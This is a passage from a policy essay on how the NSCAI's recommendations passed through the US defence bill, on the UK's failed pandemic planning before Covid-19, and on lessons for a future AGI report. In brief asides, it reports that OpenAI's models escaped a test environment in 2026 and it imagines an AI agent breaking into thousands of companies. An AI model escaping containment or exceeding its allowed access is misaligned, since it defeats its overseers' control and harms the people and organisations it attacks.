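Congress adopted some recommendations only in part, which also complicates any count. The commission had proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, with leaders from both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* shows that the members Congress named were all from the Pentagon, and that the committee was due to close in October 2024. This could count as a success, half a success or a failure. Congress used a similar design in section 1535, which ordered a Pentagon report on advanced AI.

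The commission also wrote draft legislation, which congressional offices could edit instead of starting from scratch. If a report recommends only that the government hire more AI experts, an office still has to work out which law to change, which official should get the power to hire them and how long that power should last. Draft text probably saves the most time on small administrative changes, which rarely interest a politician enough to justify weeks of staff work.

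After the final report came out, the commission's staff stayed on for six months. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* says staff planned to work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon's AI centre, while commissioners would focus on getting proposals into the next defence bill.

Larger proposals had less success. The final report called for a Digital Service Academy, a new university to train civil servants in technology, and for non-defence AI research spending to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Congress had enacted neither by the time the commission closed in October 2021.

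### The defence bill and its limits

Most federal AI legislation passed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has still gone through the annual defence bill, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 sections on AI in the defence act for 2026.

This gives a commission a new chance every year, and the commission doesn't have to persuade Congress to find time for a separate AI law. But the act for 2026 is 1,259 pages long, and few members can study every section before they vote. British MPs debated embryo research for years, and the public knew what the MPs were voting on. A rule on who may build the most powerful AI systems should probably get its own debate too, though a short clause on hiring can reasonably pass without one.

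A defence bill is also poorly suited to civilian policy. Congress has sometimes included civilian measures in one, such as the money for non-defence research, but the committees that write it specialise in weapons, soldiers and military budgets. They would have little reason to take up a proposal to replace lost income tax.

### Industry ties and competition with China

Besides Schmidt, the NSCAI's members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior AI specialists from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sold cloud services that the government would need if it used more AI, and critics objected that these members were advising the government to spend more on their own employers' products. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for access to the commission's records and meetings, and in 2020 a federal judge held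 that open-meeting requirements applied to the commission.

Defenders replied that the government needed people who had built large AI systems, few of whom worked outside industry, and that members were subject to federal ethics rules. The first point is true, but a report can draw on industry experts without giving them a vote, as *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* later did. The later dispute over Jim Hagemann Snabe's business interests raised much the same problem in Europe.

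The commission's membership may also have narrowed the range of its advice. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Delivers Latest Recommendations To White House, Congress* reports that in July 2020 Work said the commissioners were "all of the same mind" about the need to organise, resource and train the government to use AI. By Warnock's standard, such easy agreement is a reason to ask who was missing, and the commission had no member from a trade union or a civil liberties group.

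Other critics objected to the commission's emphasis on staying ahead of China. They feared that treating AI as a race would encourage both countries to take less care over safety and make agreements harder to reach. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons were especially unhappy, because the commission supported developing such weapons, provided they were used only when commanders authorised them and international law allowed it.

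The commission answered that China was already competing, and it doubted that China or Russia would keep to a ban. It also recommended talks with both countries and wanted them to join the United States in promising that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. This shows that countries can compete and still cooperate in limited ways, though it doesn't show that the commission caused the agreement.

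Both parties in Congress were worried about China, so the commission's focus on it probably helped the recommendations pass. That focus also influenced which problems the commission treated as urgent. The final report contained much less advice on unemployment or the concentration of private power, partly because Congress had asked for a report on national security.

### What could work for a report on AGI

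Draft text helps most when legislators broadly agree and are short of time. It would have done little for embryo research in 1985, when most MPs who voted wanted a ban. A clear limit is more useful when people disagree, because doubters can see exactly what they are being asked to accept. A report on AGI could supply finished clauses for hiring model testers or reporting incidents, and use the slower British approach for decisions such as how much authority governments may give to AI.

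The EU's budget for 2028–34 is the nearest opportunity in Europe, which has no annual bill quite like the American defence act. If the Commission ordered a report in early 2027 and received it six months later, much of the bargaining might be over. Its writers would need to send their spending proposals first, as the NSCAI did, and finish the rest afterwards.

They would also need to stay involved. Warnock and McLaren spent six years explaining their proposals to politicians, and the NSCAI's staff had six months set aside for the same work. Negele and colleagues plan a public presentation to national leaders, but if the lead authors left the next day, officials who hadn't heard the arguments would do the drafting. Paying a few team members for another year would cost little compared with the report.

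## Why did pandemic plans fail to prepare countries for Covid-19?

A government may pass a law or publish a plan and still be unable to cope with an emergency. Pandemic planning is a better test of preparedness, because governments spent years on it and then had to use the results. In 2019 people in Britain and abroad widely believed that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, and by June 2023 the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving it.

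*Module 1* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic and that its planning system was too complicated for anyone to lead properly. The inquiry is chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett and can compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence.

### A strategy for coping with influenza

When Covid-19 arrived, the UK's only national pandemic strategy was for influenza. Officials had written it after the 2009 swine flu pandemic and published it in November 2011. In *First post-2009 national pandemic plan published in Europe*, the EU's disease control agency (ECDC) said the draft might be the first European plan to take account of that pandemic. But swine flu had been mild, and Hallett thinks this gave the government a false sense of security.

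The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* argued that central and local planners needed a consistent basis for their work. It assumed that half the population could fall ill, and that 2.5 per cent of those people could die if no treatment worked. It also considered it almost certainly impossible to stop a new virus from spreading, either abroad or on arrival, so it aimed to cope with as many as 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. It contained nothing on suppression, which means acting strongly enough to make an epidemic shrink.

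The government's risk assessments had the same gap. For each type of emergency, officials planned around a "reasonable worst-case scenario". They had only two such scenarios for infectious disease, and Covid-19 fell between them.

| | Influenza pandemic (2019 scenario) | New infectious disease (2019 scenario) | Covid-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | 22 million recorded cases |
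| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | More than 225,000 |
| Main response | Treat the sick and manage the deaths | Basic contact tracing | Lockdowns, mass testing and vaccines |

The figures for a new disease came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which killed 774 people worldwide. The government's scientific advisers had warned that they couldn't estimate how likely a larger outbreak was or how much damage it would do. Officials planned only for a small outbreak like SARS.

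Mengesha and colleagues blame the failure on the spread of Covid-19 by people without symptoms, which the plans had not anticipated, but this is only part of the explanation. Hallett's table of past pandemics shows that infection without symptoms was also widespread in influenza pandemics, though not in SARS. Symptomless spread was therefore a bigger problem for the plan based on SARS, because contact tracers usually start from people who are visibly ill.

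### Did Britain plan for the wrong disease or the wrong goal?

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster rather than prevent it. If he is right, the strategy would have served Britain badly even in a severe influenza pandemic. But influenza usually passes from one person to the next faster than Covid-19 did in 2020, which gives contact tracers less time. Giving up on containment was more reasonable for influenza than for a coronavirus, so the two mistakes are hard to separate.

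Officials also had a serious defence. Experts across the Western world considered influenza the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to develop many pandemic scenarios. The government instead relied on adapting its influenza plans to other diseases.

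People had given warnings before Covid-19, although an inquiry held afterwards can easily make the threat look more obvious than it was. A 2010 review of the swine flu response noted that officials might mistake a worst-case scenario for a prediction. In 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that departments were not using the national risk assessment consistently to decide how to prevent emergencies. In 2018 the World Health Organization listed coronaviruses, along with an unknown "Disease X", as urgent subjects for research.

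The 2011 strategy also shows the danger of giving every ministry the same assumption. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland could have written their own strategies, but all three adopted the UK's. Scotland's risk assessment was largely the UK's with Scottish population figures substituted. A report on AGI could create the same problem if it covered only small incidents and a runaway superintelligence. Governments might then have no plan for an ordinary AI agent that broke into thousands of companies at once.

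### Many bodies and little leadership

Public Health England, the agency responsible for much of the planning, had separate teams for corporate resilience, training, exercises, behavioural science, mapping and modelling, among others. There were also two national boards for pandemic influenza. Hallett found that, despite these groups, England had no permanent capacity to respond on a large scale to a health emergency until the government created the UK Health Security Agency in October 2021.

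The Department of Health was in charge of pandemic planning, but it couldn't order other ministries to help. For example, it needed the Home Office to set up health checks at the border. A 2017 review found no document explaining how the agencies working there should cooperate. The Treasury had no economic plan for a pandemic either. George Osborne, who was chancellor until 2016, said nobody had considered asking the whole population to stay at home for months.

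Hallett wants the Cabinet Office, which has the prime minister's authority, to lead on emergencies that affect the whole country. This would help settle disputes between ministries, but a central body can also lose interest. A committee of ministers responsible for overseeing such threats stopped meeting after February 2017. An AGI report that recommended a new coordinating committee would need to include a way for parliament or the public to find out if the committee stopped meeting.

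### What happened to the lessons of Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. They came from national and local government, the health service and six prisons. In the scenario, the country was in the seventh week of an outbreak that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

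The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons. They found that hospitals, social care and services handling the dead couldn't expand enough, and that organisations were planning separately. They concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

The exercise began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, so nobody practised stopping the virus early on. Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, didn't get the final report until 2020, after another organisation had gone to court over it.

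In March 2017 the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the findings. Its work plan omitted three ideas that ministers had discussed the month before: keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and considering more radical ways to control transmission. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, partly because the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the EU without a deal. Evidence to the Inquiry showed that by June 2020, almost four years after the exercise, the government had fully implemented only eight of the 22 lessons.

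Even the uncompleted work reassured people. Hancock told the Inquiry that when he heard about the board, he thought everything was in hand.

Exercise Alice, a smaller exercise held in February 2016, came closer to the pandemic that followed. It tested how England would handle MERS, a deadly coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined people the year before, and the exercise produced 12 actions. These included writing a briefing on the South Korean outbreak and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The Department of Health didn't assign the actions to anyone, and neither of these two was finished before Covid-19.

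Cygnus and Alice show why a government's preparedness shouldn't be judged by the number of exercises it holds. Both exercises revealed weaknesses, but no one had to report publicly on whether the government had fixed them. An official might have needed a few weeks to write the missing briefing on South Korea.

### What Britain has changed since

Hallett made ten recommendations and asked the UK's four governments to respond within six months. All four had responded by 17 January 2025, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module*. Some of the main changes came later.

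HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* describes Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, as the largest pandemic exercise in British history, involving every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums. In the government's 2026 review of emergency response capabilities, a "red team" challenged the results for the first time, as Hallett had wanted.

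In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 pandemic strategy. The new one has five goals and runs to 2030, according to ADPH's *Pandemic preparedness strategy published* (2026). The government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* says the UK Health Security Agency will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing. Officials will also prepare options for protecting communities, so that ministers don't have to invent them during an outbreak.

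These changes address the right weaknesses, but some will take years. Hallett had urged governments to keep the basic structure of the testing and tracing systems they built during Covid-19. The agency's plan to build new services suggests that Britain didn't keep enough of the old ones. The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, called the strategy an important step but asked for clearer governance and lasting support for the workforce (FPH (2026)).

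Openness has improved less. Hallett wanted governments to publish the findings of each exercise within three months and an action plan within six. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) says it used early findings from Pegasus, but the government won't publish the full report until winter 2026, about a year after the exercise. Until then, outsiders have little way to check whether the strategy addresses the worst problems the exercise found.

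### Did the Global Health Security Index predict deaths?

The Global Health Security Index was one reason people thought Britain was well prepared. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 using 140 questions in six categories:

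- preventing outbreaks;
- detecting and reporting them;
- responding quickly;
- the strength of the health system;
- compliance with international standards;
- the risk environment, which includes political stability and public trust.

The United States came first with 83.5 points, the UK second with 77.9 and South Korea ninth with 70.2. The researchers used only public information, and many questions asked whether a country had a particular law or plan. A government could therefore gain points for a published plan that would work badly. The researchers did warn that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was only 40.2.

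By the end of 2020, more than 70,000 people in the UK had died of Covid-19, compared with about 900 in South Korea. The United States also had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. Two things make simple comparisons like these misleading as evidence against the index.

A country's death rate from Covid-19 depended partly on the age of its population, because the disease was far more dangerous to older people. Suppose it kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and infects the same share of every age group. It will then kill 1.08 per cent of those infected in a country where a fifth of people are over 65, but only about 0.3 per cent in a country where 4 per cent are. The older country's death rate is nearly four times as high, even if both governments respond equally well.

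Differences in record-keeping also bias the comparison. If the younger country records only one Covid-19 death in three, its official rate falls to 0.1 per cent, and the older country appears to do 11 times worse. These figures are invented, but real comparisons have the same bias because countries with high scores tend to be richer, with older populations and better death records.

Researchers who tried to correct for this reached different conclusions. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators adjusted for factors such as age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores, including the index, and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Age explained about 47 per cent of the differences between countries in that share. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

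Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable result in *BMJ Global Health* in 2023. After adjusting for age and national income, they found that countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. But the link did not appear when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers had also helped to produce the index.

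The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the second, the category most strongly linked to fewer deaths was the risk environment, which fits the first study's finding on trust. Neither study gives strong evidence that more plans saved lives. They also don't show that preparation was useless, because the index measured preparation badly and comparing countries can't show how a country would have fared without its plans.

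An index of countries' readiness for AGI would have similar problems. It could easily rank a country highly for its strategies, institutes and laws even if its officials had never tried to shut down a dangerous model.

### What South Korea changed after MERS

South Korea's preparations came from a failure. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS home from the Middle East, and it spread through hospitals. The outbreak infected 186 people, killed 38 and led the authorities to quarantine about 17,000. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which angered the public. It then made several changes that were in place by 2020:

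- **Powers.** Health officials could use phone location data and card payments to trace an infected person's movements, and had to tell the public where infected people had been.
- **Tests.** The regulator could quickly authorise new tests in an emergency, and public and private laboratories were ready to run them.
- **Staff.** The law required at least 30 outbreak investigators in national government, with more in the regions. An emergency centre operated around the clock.
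- **Beds.** Hospitals had more isolation rooms and spare capacity.

South Korean officials had also run an exercise in December 2019 about a family who caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only four confirmed cases, they asked companies to develop tests for the new virus. The regulator authorised the first test eight days later.

Britain developed its own test early, but it couldn't expand testing in the same way. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that no steps had been taken before the pandemic to expand laboratory capacity in an emergency. The agency called an outbreak of a few hundred cases "large scale". The Department of Health had paused its work on East Asian quarantine methods to save staff time.

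South Korea's low death toll doesn't prove that these reforms were decisive. Its land border is closed, so nearly all travellers arrive by air or sea, and many people were already used to wearing masks. The system also struggled in the city of Daegu, where some patients died while waiting for a hospital bed. Officials published such detailed information about infected people's movements that neighbours could sometimes identify them. Hallett's account of South Korea relies largely on a statement by Jeremy Hunt, a former British health secretary, rather than on a separate study of the reforms.

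South Korea's testing speed is better evidence than its death toll that preparation helped, because it depended directly on powers and laboratories the country had prepared. It also shows that a government can learn from an outbreak much smaller than the one it later faces. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in 2026 could likewise help governments prepare for larger AI incidents if they changed their laws and staffing in response.

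### Plans and capacity

A government can plan to do more than it has the capacity to do with its people, equipment, money and legal powers. Britain had a plan for treating dangerous airborne diseases, but the four specialist centres meant to carry it out had eight beds in total, enough for a handful of patients and far too few for a pandemic.

Questions about capacity are harder to answer with a document. A minister could ask how many tests the country's laboratories can process next week, how many more they could process in a month, and when someone last checked. For AI, the equivalent might be how many frontier models a government institute can test at once. Asking such questions is close to the capability-based planning that Mengesha and colleagues propose.

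Governments probably neglect idle capacity mainly because it costs money. Hallett cites an estimate that Covid-19 will cost the British government more than £376 billion. If a pandemic that severe comes once a century, the average cost is about £3.76 billion a year. Measures that cut that cost by a tenth would be worth about £376 million a year, even without counting the lives saved. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain spent an average of about £380,000 a year on research projects designed to start as soon as a pandemic did.

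Leaders can act too late even when a country has tested its capacity to respond. In its second report, published in November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the UK's four governments had repeatedly done "too little, too late" (*Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*). It also found that acting sooner could have saved more than 20,000 lives (Dunton 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Better planning might have reduced this delay, because ministers would have debated lockdowns in advance. But they would still have had to decide to impose one while few people had died.

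### Where the plans helped

Britain's preparations had some successes. After the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, officials screened travellers, traced contacts and set up specialist treatment. The UK had only three cases, and none of those patients infected anyone else. Britain had enough capacity to carry out its plans for a small outbreak of a known disease.

Earlier work also helped during Covid-19. Officials had drafted an influenza bill after Exercise Cygnus, and the government based the Coronavirus Act on it, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. According to the most senior official at the Department of Health, the country as a whole never ran out of protective equipment, although some hospitals and care homes ran short. The UK Vaccine Network, which the government set up after Ebola, had funded work at Oxford on a MERS vaccine, and the same team used that technology for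 its Covid-19 vaccine.

Hallett also praises the aims of the 2011 strategy, which included limiting harm to society and the economy as well as to health. The strategy called for a flexible response in proportion to the danger, but it gave ministers little help in choosing that response, and the government abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

The most useful preparations were those that officials could adapt to whatever disease appeared, such as a draft law, a stockpile or a vaccine technology. A report on AGI could recommend similarly adaptable preparations, such as draft emergency powers, contracts for extra computing capacity, and trained staff whom agencies could call on at short notice.
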